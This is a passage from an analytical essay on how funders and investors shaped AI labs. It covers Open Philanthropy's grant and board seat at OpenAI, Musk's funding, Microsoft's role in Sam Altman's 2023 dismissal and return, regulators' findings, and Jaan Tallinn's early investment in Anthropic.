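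Toner's recollections are also the best evidence of what the seat was like when Karnofsky gave it up. She thought the board had wanted someone agreeable who would not "rock the boat too much". In 2021, she said, serving on it was like being on the board of a venture-backed start-up, where directors help out, do what the chief executive thinks is right and try not to meddle. A board with those habits would have listened politely to a colleague who raised safety concerns, and "holding space" may fairly describe what Karnofsky could do there.

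Defenders of the grant say that the seat proved valuable in November 2023, when Toner was one of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman. Critics answer that Altman returned within days and Toner lost her seat. Both sides are judging the grant by an event that happened more than six years later and involved a director over whom Open Philanthropy had no known authority.

### Did the grant lend OpenAI legitimacy?

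In 2017 some people thought Open Philanthropy had got its board seat at a bargain, because its $30 million grant was only 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's founders had announced. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, the essayist Ben Hoffman (2017) argued that the low price was the problem. If the money meant little to OpenAI, he reasoned, OpenAI must have been getting something else for the seat, most obviously the public support of the best-known funder of AI safety. By his count the grant exceeded all of Open Philanthropy's other grants in the field combined, so onlookers could also infer which organisation the funder thought most of.

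One of Hoffman's readers objected by asking for evidence that OpenAI needed such help, since it had famous founders, plenty of money and all the talent it wanted. Another said they had never met anyone who took the grant as proof that OpenAI was serious about safety. Hoffman replied that he was less worried about people who already knew the subject than about those who would come to it a year later. He expected these newcomers to see OpenAI on the list of Open Philanthropy's safety grants, notice that the other safety organisations, which relied on the same funder, were not criticising OpenAI, and take the silence for agreement.

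The endorsement most plausibly affected people who were deciding where to work. Critics of the grant have said, based on what they saw at conferences and on job boards, that it encouraged people worried about AI to take jobs at OpenAI. One researcher who on balance supported the grant thought that such recruits mattered far more than the $30 million. He guessed that people with these motives had brought powerful AI forward by six months to three years, though he thought most of them would have gone to OpenAI without the grant. This is only a personal estimate, but it suggests that an endorsement can have larger effects than the money that comes with it.

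### Did the money speed OpenAI up?

One reader told Hoffman that OpenAI's $1 billion was only a pledge, and that $30 million might be a much larger share of the cash it had. Hoffman answered that this would be worse, because Open Philanthropy would then be substantially enlarging an organisation he thought increased the danger.

OpenAI's non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else, according to OpenAI's own figures, reported in Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024). Open Philanthropy's $30 million was roughly a fifth of that total. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, which implies a budget of about $32 million. A $10 million payment would have covered nearly a third of that budget.

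OpenAI was more than a year old when it received the grant, so defenders are right that it would have existed anyway. The useful comparison is with an OpenAI that had less money or had to accept worse terms. The defender who had reviewed the correspondence thought that, without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have gone to investors and set up its for-profit company sooner, or its original donors would have given more. He even hoped that the grant had slowed things down.

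A critic answered with a model of research as a lottery, using invented odds: each experiment costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of a breakthrough. Thirty experiments would then have a 26% chance of producing at least one. For a laboratory that can already afford 100, another 30 would raise the chance from 63% to 73%. The defender objected that investors back laboratories for reaching smaller milestones, and that OpenAI could in theory have drawn on the rest of the $1 billion. The second point looks weak now, because most of Musk's share never arrived. The $30 million therefore seems more likely to have sped up OpenAI's work modestly before 2019 than not at all, but it can hardly have mattered after Microsoft's investment.

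### Karnofsky's personal ties

Open Philanthropy disclosed in 2017 that two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were researchers at OpenAI. It also disclosed that both shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Open Philanthropy had relied in large part on its technical advisers when it judged OpenAI one of the two most suitable laboratories, though it also consulted other laboratories and safety organisations.

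Few people were working on AI risk in 2017 and many of them knew each other, so a funder without friends in the field might have had neither the knowledge nor the access. Open Philanthropy counted the existing relationships as an advantage because they would make communication easier. But they also made the grant harder to judge. One of the review questions was how well OpenAI's leaders agreed with Open Philanthropy about risk, which is difficult to assess impartially when the evidence comes from one's housemates.

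Karnofsky eventually lost the seat because of these ties, since he could not easily oversee one laboratory while his wife ran another. He joined Anthropic himself in January 2025, so anything he now says about OpenAI comes from an employee of a competitor. Mathews and Goldman reported that he works on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of more powerful models.

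Christiano has since joined the same board as an expert with a government background rather than as a funder's representative. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, as the non-profit is now called, appointed him a director and a member of its Safety and Security Committee, with an observer seat on the board of the business. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that he did not think the industry, OpenAI included, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Open Philanthropy had published nothing so blunt in 2017, when it described OpenAI's leaders as highly aligned with its own values. Such a disclaimer partly answers Hoffman's objection, although OpenAI still benefits from Christiano's reputation.

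### Musk: more money and a demand for control

Musk gave OpenAI more than Open Philanthropy did, and his influence is easier to document. When Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman were planning to raise $100 million, Musk told them by email to announce $1 billion so that OpenAI would not look hopeless beside Google and Facebook. He offered to cover whatever others did not provide, and they announced the $1 billion. The change he requested made OpenAI more ambitious but had nothing to do with making it careful.

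Musk paid far less than he had offered. Under questioning at the 2026 trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, he said he had paid $38 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported Altman's testimony that Musk had pushed for a controlling stake or a merger with his car company, Tesla. Musk presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission. Both accounts could be true, since a man who distrusts everyone else with a dangerous technology may want to control it himself. The jury sided with OpenAI.

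Musk did not get control, and he left the board in 2018. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) mentions the claim that Shivon Zilis, a director until 2023 and the mother of four of his children, kept him informed of the board's decisions after he left. By then he had no vote, and OpenAI had found other people to pay for its computers.

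## The dismissal of Sam Altman and the power of OpenAI's financial backers

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. They had the legal right to do so without any investor's consent. By the following Tuesday night, they had agreed to take him back, and three of the four were leaving the board. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and helped Altman to return, had no seat or vote on that board.

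OpenAI's board used its strongest formal power, the power to dismiss the chief executive, but within five days it gave way to the informal power of Microsoft and of staff who owned shares. Microsoft was not a safety-motivated investor, and nothing suggests that it stepped in to make OpenAI either more or less careful.

### What the board and Microsoft each held

The non-profit still governed all of OpenAI, including its capped-profit subsidiary. Its directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. According to Time, Altman had helped design this arrangement. Three of the six directors were OpenAI executives: Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Helen Toner, technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer website Quora.

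The best account of Microsoft's position comes from Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which read internal documents from Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Microsoft's formal rights went little further than the vetoes that financial investors usually get. The 2019 and 2021 agreements had also let Microsoft appoint a director to the non-profit, but it never did. The 2023 agreement, under which it invested another $10 billion, did not include that right. A Microsoft director might have heard about the dismissal in advance, but this isn't certain, because Brockman was a director and said the others had not involved him.

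Microsoft's practical hold on OpenAI was much stronger. It was OpenAI's only supplier of computing power and held an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology. OpenAI could use the technology itself, and the licence did not cover AGI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described further rights when he testified in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The local news site Piedmont Exedra reported that Microsoft could place 20 of its own employees inside OpenAI and take part in "major decisions" that affected how OpenAI sold its technology.

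Microsoft and OpenAI depended on each other. GeekWire reported that Microsoft couldn't afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for its own researchers, so it had taken what Nadella called a "massive dependency" on OpenAI. An investor in that position can't easily sell its stake and leave, and it has strong reasons to intervene when the company it depends on seems about to collapse.

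### Five days in November

On Friday, the board announced that it had lost confidence in Altman because he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it, but gave no example. It made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and removed Brockman as a director. Brockman resigned from OpenAI a few hours later. Microsoft had less than an hour's notice. Nadella thought the directors' handling of it was "amateur city", according to Courthouse News. He testified that they should have called him first, since Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, and that he could not get clear answers from them afterwards.

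Within 24 hours of Altman's dismissal, Microsoft had a backup plan to take in OpenAI's executives and much of its staff, according to The American Bazaar's report on Nadella's testimony. Murati tried to rehire Altman, and the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Just before midnight on Sunday, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would run a new AI research laboratory inside Microsoft.

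On Monday, about 700 employees, a large majority of the staff, signed a public letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and then resigned. That evening Jones (2023), in *Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes*, reported Nadella's comment that "surprises are bad". Nadella wanted changes in how OpenAI was governed but did not say whether Microsoft would ask for a board seat.

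The employees also had money at stake. The venture firm Thrive Capital had been preparing to lead a purchase of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at more than $80 billion. For many of them this was a rare chance to turn years of work into cash, and a company without its leaders would not have fetched that price. Many were surely also loyal to Altman, or angry that nobody would explain the decision, and these motives cannot be separated. But employees of an ordinary charity have no shares to lose. By paying its staff partly in equity, OpenAI had made them financial backers too, and unlike outside investors, they could stop work.

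On Tuesday morning Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, publicly confirmed that Microsoft would hire any OpenAI employee who wanted to come. This made the employees' threat to resign much more credible. Seven hundred people looking for work separately would have ended up at different companies, and some would have decided to stay. Microsoft could offer them the same colleagues, the computers they were already using and, through its licence, much of the same technology. If they had left, the directors would have kept legal control of OpenAI but lost nearly all its staff.

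That night OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive. Toner and McCauley would resign, and Bret Taylor, a software executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, would join D'Angelo on a new board. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman and then to reinstate him, also lost his seat. He testified that he had changed his vote as "a Hail Mary" because he feared the turmoil would destroy OpenAI.

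The CMA later examined Microsoft's role in Altman's return and concluded that the company had been "an influential actor, rather than a driver". Microsoft had hardly any direct contact with the directors, and OpenAI's own executives and staff had organised the letter. But the CMA also thought that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's active support. The CMA could demand documents from both companies, so its findings rest on better evidence than most claims about what would have happened without an investor. But it could not separate the effect of Microsoft's offer from that of the employees' threat, because each depended on the other.

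### Who chose the new directors

Some of the messages about the new board became public at the trial. On the Tuesday, Altman discussed candidates by text with Nadella, Scott and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* describes an unredacted version of the thread, in which the Microsoft executives suggested more than a dozen people. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and to Bing Gordon, a venture capitalist with long ties to Amazon. He admitted in court that he objected because Google and Amazon compete with Microsoft in AI. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation whom Nadella had suggested, joined the board in March 2024.

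By the evening Altman proposed a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, with himself as chief executive but not a director. Smith thought Summers was too mercurial and risky. Altman said he would accept Summers, given "where we [are] right now", and asked, "can you guys live with it?" Nadella asked whether he could call Summers that night.

Musk's lawyers presented the thread as proof that Microsoft was shaping a charity's board without any right to. Nadella answered that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. The CMA's view was closer to Nadella's. It concluded that Altman had consulted Microsoft but that Microsoft's role was not decisive. The outcome supports that conclusion. Microsoft's president had opposed one of the three new directors, and another had just voted to dismiss Altman. Altman's wording suggests that he too was settling for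 terms he disliked, presumably because the outgoing directors still had to agree to them.

Nadella's objections may still have mattered, since neither Greene nor Gordon joined the board. At a minimum, Microsoft, an investor with no right to choose directors, was able to comment on the candidates before the board was settled.

Microsoft used that opportunity to look for experienced managers. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of his suggestions came from a safety background, Nadella replied that he hadn't thought safety was the problem. He wanted a board mature enough to make sure OpenAI "doesn't blow up". Microsoft seems to have understood the crisis mainly as a quarrel between colleagues. In an email to other executives on the Sunday, Scott said that Sutskever had been increasingly at odds with Altman (Internal Tech Emails, 2026, *The fate of civilization is at stake*). Rosie Campbell, who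 worked on safety at OpenAI at the time, testified that she worried because the new directors lacked the safety experience of the ones who had left. This could have happened without anyone at Microsoft wanting a less careful OpenAI, because an investor who treats a dispute as a management failure will look for people who can fix it.

### The former directors' account

In video testimony at the trial, McCauley and Toner described a long loss of trust with no single cause. McCauley said OpenAI's structure existed to resist pressure from investors, but could work only if the chief executive kept the directors informed. A board that meets a few times a year knows little about a laboratory beyond what its managers report. If the directors can't rely on those reports, they can't tell whether the company is being careful, and their votes are not much use.

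Several of the directors' complaints concern information they say Altman failed to share or misrepresented. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that the board had no notice of the decision to release ChatGPT to the public, and that directors worried Altman wasn't disclosing possible conflicts of interest. McCauley also testified that Altman lied to another director by claiming that McCauley wanted to remove Toner, who had published a paper that implied some criticism of OpenAI's approach to safety. Fortune (2026) quotes Toner as saying that the concerns were about Altman's honesty and candour and "his resistance of board oversight".

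The directors who dismissed Altman had support from senior staff. Toner said the process began when Sutskever confided in her and other directors. At their request he wrote a report, which accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment unsuited to developing AGI safely. The directors relied partly on this report when they voted. Murati testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported. Yet she had tried to bring him back, so she evidently did not think this justified dismissing him the way the board did.

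Campbell testified at the trial that Microsoft had released GPT-4 in India through its search engine, Bing, before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated the model, according to NeuronFeed's *Musk lawsuit puts OpenAI safety practices under legal scrutiny*. She didn't think the release had been very dangerous, but she wanted OpenAI to have procedures that people could rely on others to follow. CryptoRank calls the incident one of the warning signs behind the dismissal, though neither site's short summary is strong evidence of why the directors acted. The incident reveals more about safety culture than anything in the text messages, because OpenAI's largest investor went ahead without waiting for its safety procedure.

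The directors gave almost none of their account in November 2023, which seriously weakens it. Employees deciding whether to sign the letter had one sentence about candour to weigh against a leader they knew and shares they wanted to sell. The directors may have had good reasons for saying so little, including confidentiality and protecting the people who had complained to them, but their examples emerged far too late to change anyone's mind.

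### The case for Altman

Altman's supporters can point to an outside investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, which the new board hired. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, according to OpenAI. In March 2024 it reported a breakdown of trust between the old board and Altman and Brockman. According to Taylor's summary of the findings in OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024), the old board had acted in good faith, but its concerns did not arise from product safety or security, or from OpenAI's finances. The firm also found that the directors had been within their rights but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", according to Best of AI's *Review completed, Altman, Brockman to continue to lead OpenAI*. Gerut (2024) reported in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* that the directors had given Altman no chance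 to respond and had not foreseen how much their decision would destabilise the company. After the review the new board said it had full confidence in Altman and Brockman, and Altman rejoined the board.

The review was thorough but not fully independent. Taylor and Summers chose the law firm and oversaw its work, and both had gained their board seats through the settlement that brought Altman back. OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders cannot check how the firm weighed the complaints.

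WilmerHale's findings conflict less with the former directors' account than they appear to. The firm found that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal, and Toner and McCauley don't claim they had. They say they could no longer trust what they were told, which would make it impossible to oversee safety or anything else. The disagreement is over whether that justified dismissing a chief executive without warning. If the board had first confronted Altman with the evidence, it might have won more support from the staff, and it would at least have had an answer ready when Nadella called. But the warning might also have given Altman time to organise against the board.

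There is a safety argument for reinstating Altman too. If the directors had held out, much of the work would probably have continued at Microsoft, whose own board answers to ordinary shareholders, and OpenAI's non-profit would have lost what influence it had over the technology. Shear, who had been chief executive for about two days, wrote that Altman's return was the path that "maximized safety" while doing right by everyone involved, according to Fortune (2023). On this view, the directors could no longer win once the staff were ready to move, and giving way preserved some of that influence. The drawback is that the same reasoning can force any board to back down if its staff have somewhere else to go.

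In a 2024 article for The Economist, which Time quotes, Toner and McCauley argued that self-regulation by AI companies would be unenforceable under the pressure of large profits, and that governments had to play an active role.

### What the Musk trial decided

The trial settled none of this, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The nine-member advisory jury reached that finding unanimously on 18 May 2026, after less than two hours. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted the verdict the same day. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The judge said that when the time limit expired was a question of fact and that plenty of evidence supported the jury's answer, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

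Musk had also accused Microsoft of helping OpenAI betray its charitable purpose. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explained that the jury did not need to consider this accusation because Musk had brought his main claims too late. The trial therefore produced sworn testimony and private messages about Microsoft's influence, but no ruling on whether that influence was proper.

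### What competition authorities found

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened its inquiry into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI three weeks after Altman's dismissal. British merger law distinguishes *material influence*, which means being able to affect a company's policy, from *de facto control*, which means being able to determine it. An investor that moves from the first to the second can trigger a merger review even if it buys no shares. Microsoft accepted during the inquiry that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. The deadline for reviewing that had passed, so the CMA considered only whether Microsoft had since gained de facto control.

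In March 2025 it decided that Microsoft had not, though it did have a "high degree of material influence". The evidence came from three sources:

- **Money.** Microsoft had used its position as the largest funder to exert considerable influence over OpenAI's commercial policy. This weakened in October 2024, when OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from a group of investors that included Thrive Capital and SoftBank as well as Microsoft.
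- **Computing power.** As OpenAI's exclusive supplier, Microsoft could put significant pressure on it. In January 2025 Microsoft relaxed the arrangement and accepted a right of first refusal over most new capacity, so OpenAI could buy some of it elsewhere.
- **Technology rights.** In early 2023 OpenAI asked Microsoft about a planned collaboration with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft rival's or with Microsoft's own, and the collaboration did not go ahead. Microsoft did, however, accept a deal between OpenAI and Apple.

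OpenAI's account changed during the inquiry. It first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither control nor material influence, and that OpenAI alone decided how to divide its resources between research, safety work and products. In September 2024 it submitted a list of five critical inputs over which Microsoft had some power, though the public version does not name them. OpenAI had earlier had a reason to play down its dependence on Microsoft, but by then it wanted looser terms from the company, which gave it a reason to stress that dependence.

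The CMA was looking at commercial policy, and its published decision gives no example of Microsoft pressing OpenAI to do more or less safety work. The CMA removed many passages for confidentiality, so such examples may exist. According to the BBC's *UK competition watchdog drops Microsoft-OpenAI probe*, the campaign group Foxglove said the outcome showed that the regulator had been "defanged". The CMA said that finding no change of control did not mean there were no competition concerns.

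In autumn 2024 the CMA had also closed its inquiries into Google's and Amazon's investments in Anthropic. It did not believe Google had gained even material influence over the company, and Anthropic's British business was too small for the Amazon deal to qualify for review.

In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a staff report on all three partnerships, which it said involved more than $20 billion of investment. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said that such partnerships could lock AI developers in, deprive start-ups of what they need to build AI, and reveal sensitive information. Two commissioners dissented in part (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). The law firm Troutman considered the report's significance uncertain under the new administration (*Cloud and Competition Policy*, 2025).

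Neither authority was studying safety, but investors could also use the sources of influence they describe to promote it. A cloud company could make access to its next supercomputer conditional on a safety test, and a developer with no other supplier would have to take that condition seriously. Grant-makers and small early shareholders have nothing comparable to withhold.

### Microsoft's observer

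In December 2023 Microsoft obtained the right to send a non-voting observer to the non-profit's board. This addressed the complaint Nadella had made during the crisis, since an observer would normally hear about big decisions before the public did, but it gave Microsoft no power to stop those decisions.

Microsoft gave up its right to a board observer in July 2024, while the CMA was investigating. The CMA counted this as a sign that Microsoft's influence had limits. It probably made little practical difference, because by the CMA's account Microsoft was already in regular contact with OpenAI's senior managers and had influenced events in November 2023 without an observer. For a company that supplies an AI developer's computing power, a place in the boardroom may not be worth the attention it attracts from regulators.

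### The structure since October 2025

OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, in October 2025. Microsoft then held about 27% of it, worth roughly $135 billion, according to People Matters' *Nadella defends Microsoft OpenAI partnership in Musk v Altman courtroom showdown*. Nadella acknowledged in court that this was more than the OpenAI Foundation's stake. The deal also removed the cap on Microsoft's returns and gave it rights to technology developed after AGI, which its original agreement had excluded.

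The Foundation kept formal power over OpenAI Group because it appoints the directors and can remove them, even if Microsoft or any other shareholder objects. Its Safety and Security Committee oversees safety practices across the whole organisation and can halt the release of a model under terms that the attorneys general of Delaware and California secured in 2025. In 2023 the board's main sanction was to dismiss the chief executive, which put the whole company at risk. Delaying one product is a much smaller step, and employees are far less likely to resign over it.

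Other changes make a confrontation harder to win. Testimony at the trial put OpenAI's value at more than $850 billion, about ten times what it was in November 2023, so staff and investors would have far more to lose. The Foundation's own wealth consists largely of OpenAI shares, so a decision that hurt the company would also leave the Foundation less money for its charitable work. Taylor chairs both boards and Altman is a director of the Foundation, so some of the people who would have to overrule the company also run it. In the days after Altman's dismissal, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel whether the same thing could happen there, and he assured them that it could not.

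Paul Christiano, the Foundation's newest director, has long worried about AI risk. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the same problem. The OpenAI Foundation called him an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, and said its governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". By contrast, Toner thought the board had wanted an agreeable colleague in 2021.

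As an observer at OpenAI Group, Christiano can hear its directors discuss a release and then argue in the Foundation's safety committee for stopping it. Replacing those directors would take a majority of the Foundation's board, which had eight members, including Altman, in May 2026. Christiano also remains a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he must now stay out of all model evaluations and anything else involving OpenAI.

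## Anthropic's first investors: Tallinn, Moskovitz and the argument about displacing other money

Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. He had sat on DeepMind's board without any traceable effect on the company, but Anthropic looked more promising, since its founders had left OpenAI at the end of 2020 partly because they thought it was neglecting safety.

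### A phone call ten years earlier

Tallinn and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had argued about AI risk a decade earlier. On 10 May 2011 they spoke by phone with Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who was assessing the Singularity Institute (now MIRI). *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) is a paraphrased transcript that Karnofsky and Tallinn both edited, so the wording may not be exactly what anyone said.

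Tallinn put the probability of "us dying from an AGI disaster" at 10% or more and compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei doubted that anyone understood the situation well enough for that comparison. He said there might be no bomb, or it might look very different from what people imagined, and the actions they associated with defusing it might be the ones most likely to set it off. Karnofsky also thought researchers might know too little to help yet. Afterwards, Karnofsky concluded that he and Tallinn disagreed far more about philosophy and how people would behave than about computer science, according to *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn*.

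Tallinn also said on the call that he could think of between two and five safety-conscious research groups, and that the world needed many more, commercial or not. He therefore already favoured companies like Anthropic ten years before he had the chance to fund it.

### The rounds of 2021 and 2022

While Amodei worked at OpenAI, Tallinn met him regularly and offered to pay for safety research there, but he never gave OpenAI any money. Semafor reports that Tallinn contacted Amodei as soon as he heard that Amodei was leaving. CzechCrunch reports instead that the founders approached Tallinn, who was among the first people they contacted. The difference matters a little because other investors were probably interested if Tallinn had to hurry, but the founders may have had few other options if they sought him out.

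The other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a funder of work on long-term risks. The data company PitchBook valued Anthropic at $461 million in this round, according to ERR's *WSJ kirjutab Jaan Tallinna teekonnast tehisintellekti ohtude eest hoiatamisel*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, but Äripäev gives $623 million. One figure may include the $124 million raised in the round and the other may not, but that would still leave $38 million of the difference unexplained. Depending on which figure is right and whether it includes the money raised, the new investors together bought between about 17% and 27% of Anthropic. Tallinn's share of the round isn't public.

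He invested again in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led a $580 million round. Bankman-Fried had ties to Anthropic's founders through effective altruism. FTX and his trading firm, Alameda Research, put in $500 million, 86% of the total and the largest investment in Anthropic's first two rounds. Cryptonewz (2024), which misdates the purchase to 2021, reports that their class B shares carried no votes, so the investment gave them no formal power over the company.

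FTX collapsed that November, and in 2024 its bankruptcy estate arranged to sell most of its Anthropic shares for $884 million. The main buyers, according to Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*, were a company tied to Abu Dhabi's Mubadala fund, which took nearly $500 million worth, the trading firm Jane Street, with nearly $100 million, and funds managed by Fidelity, with about $44 million. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic founders block Saudi Arabia from buying FTX-owned stake* reports that Anthropic's founders had the right to vet buyers and told the bankers not to sell to Saudi Arabia, partly for national security reasons.

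### Who sat on the board

Tallinn did not take a board seat himself but argued for giving one to Luke Muehlhauser, a former executive director of MIRI who worked at Open Philanthropy. He told Semafor that he wanted "a good representative of the things that I'm worried about". As a director, Muehlhauser could not simply act as Tallinn's delegate. He also had an awkward connection to the people he oversaw, because Karnofsky, the husband of Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, helped to run Open Philanthropy for much of Muehlhauser's term.

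Muehlhauser left the board in May 2024. Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors* says Muehlhauser had decided to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy, and Plushcap's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors* (2024) dates the announcement to 29 May. Muehlhauser himself said the seat conflicted with Open Philanthropy's advocacy on AI policy. Some people who followed the company closely thought he had given up the more important of his two jobs, and that Open Philanthropy could easily have found a successor with similar views. But the Long-Term Benefit Trust was due to start filling that seat in July anyway. The trust could have kept him, but the early investors could not have required it to.

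Moskovitz held shares but, as far as is known, had no board seat. NDTV Profit, citing CNBC, writes that he invested through Open Philanthropy, while other accounts of the round name him personally. If Open Philanthropy made the investment, it would have to spend any profits on its charitable purposes. In either case, Moskovitz was the main funder of Open Philanthropy, which employed Muehlhauser, so he had an indirect connection to the board.

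| Backer | Round | Place on the board | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | 2021 and 2022 | Argued for Luke Muehlhauser as director | Until May 2024 |
| Dustin Moskovitz | 2021 | None known | – |
| FTX and Alameda | 2022 | None known; shares without votes | – |
| Spark Capital | 2023 | Yasmin Razavi, director | Still there in 2026 |

Anthropic announced Razavi's appointment together with its 2023 funding round. Razavi, a partner at Spark, an ordinary venture firm, has outlasted the director whom the safety-motivated investors wanted. Anthropic's May 2024 announcement lists only directors, so it doesn't show whether Tallinn or another early backer had an observer at board meetings.

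### The argument for displacing other money

Tallinn told Semafor that his philosophy was to "displace money that doesn't care". A start-up sells a limited number of shares in each round, so a careful investor who buys some keeps somebody else out. According to ERR News' *WSJ*, his friends and colleagues similarly told the Wall Street Journal in September 2026 that if he had not invested in Anthropic, an investor less concerned about safety might have taken his place.

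Tallinn's investment displaced other money only if the round would have filled without him. For that to have made Anthropic safer, the investor he kept out must have been likely to press for speed, and Tallinn or his chosen director must have used the investment to press for care.

It is less certain than it now looks that the round would have filled without Tallinn. Amodei had helped drive the development of the language models that became ChatGPT, and Schmidt's participation suggests that Anthropic appealed to investors beyond effective altruists. But Anthropic told investors to expect research at first, which is hard to sell to a fund that wants products. People familiar with the deal told CNBC that Tallinn did not expect to make a profit. The next round also depended on Bankman-Fried, and Spark got its board seat only after ChatGPT had shown how popular chatbots could be. Anthropic would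 probably have found the money elsewhere, though perhaps later or at a lower valuation. To that extent, Tallinn's money let Anthropic grow sooner rather than displacing other investors.

If other investors were in fact queuing up, Tallinn's money could have displaced theirs, but he would probably have had little bargaining power as a careful investor. A company with plenty of offers can ignore any one backer.

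Nobody knows who the displaced investor was, or what they would have asked for. An ordinary venture firm would probably have wanted products and revenue, but it would have had a similar minority stake and dealt with the same founders as Tallinn. If he could not slow Anthropic down, it's not obvious that a careless investor with the same stake could have sped it up. Anthropic's founders could also choose their backers to some degree, as their veto on a Saudi buyer suggests.

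Displacement seems most plausible for the board seat. A venture firm that led the round would very likely have asked for a seat for one of its partners, as Spark later did. The seat instead went to Muehlhauser, who had run an AI safety institute, while the board was small and the company was still forming its habits. This could have mattered even if he never won a vote, because a commercial director would have asked different questions during those three years.

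Any such benefit was temporary. Google had invested $300 million by the spring of 2023, more than twice the $124 million raised in the first round. The 2026 stock market listing raised more than $100 billion, over 800 times as much as that round. Bankman-Fried's shares went to a sovereign fund and a trading firm, so even money from within the movement did not keep other investors out for long. An investor turned away by one laboratory can also invest in a competitor. The displacement would then make one company's shareholders more careful without changing the total amount that careless investors put into AI.

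There is no public record of what the investors' director asked for. When Muehlhauser left, Daniela Amodei thanked him for guidance that had helped Anthropic to grow in line with its mission, but companies generally say such things about departing directors. The best candidate for a real effect is the delayed launch of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Tallinn said that Anthropic could have released it much earlier but waited to deal with safety concerns. In the meantime, OpenAI released ChatGPT and took most of the attention. But Tallinn did not claim to have asked for the delay, and the founders had their own reasons for it. The delay is therefore only weak evidence of the investors' influence, though it is decent evidence about Anthropic's safety culture.

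### The objection that another laboratory adds to the race

Tallinn had doubts about the investment from the start. He told Semafor that it was great to have a safety-focused company, but that "this is proliferation", because another developer could intensify competition and speed up everyone's work.

The objection is stronger because Tallinn had also helped to fund DeepMind. Demis Hassabis planned to use DeepMind's lead for safety work, which depended on rivals staying well behind, and Anthropic was one of the laboratories that closed the gap. Amodei had warned in 2011 that attempts to defuse the bomb might set it off, and the warning applies fairly well to Anthropic, which he later founded.

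How much responsibility Tallinn bears for this depends on whether the round would have filled without him. If it would have, he displaced another investor but added almost nothing to the race. Otherwise, he displaced nobody and helped create a new competitor. The displacement argument and the proliferation objection therefore depend on the same unknown fact, and a defender of the investment can't consistently assume that other investors were waiting and also credit Tallinn with making Anthropic possible.

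A defender could say that a second-ranked laboratory needn't add to the race if it stays slightly behind the leaders. An online discussion among effective altruists, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, summarises a critic's claim that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities and would release only "second-best" models. It later released Claude 3 Opus and other systems that it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. This is one critic's reading, and impressions are difficult to verify afterwards. No public term of the 2021 investment bound Anthropic to stay behind. An investor who relies on such an understanding can do little more than complain if the company abandons it.

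### "Plan A failed"

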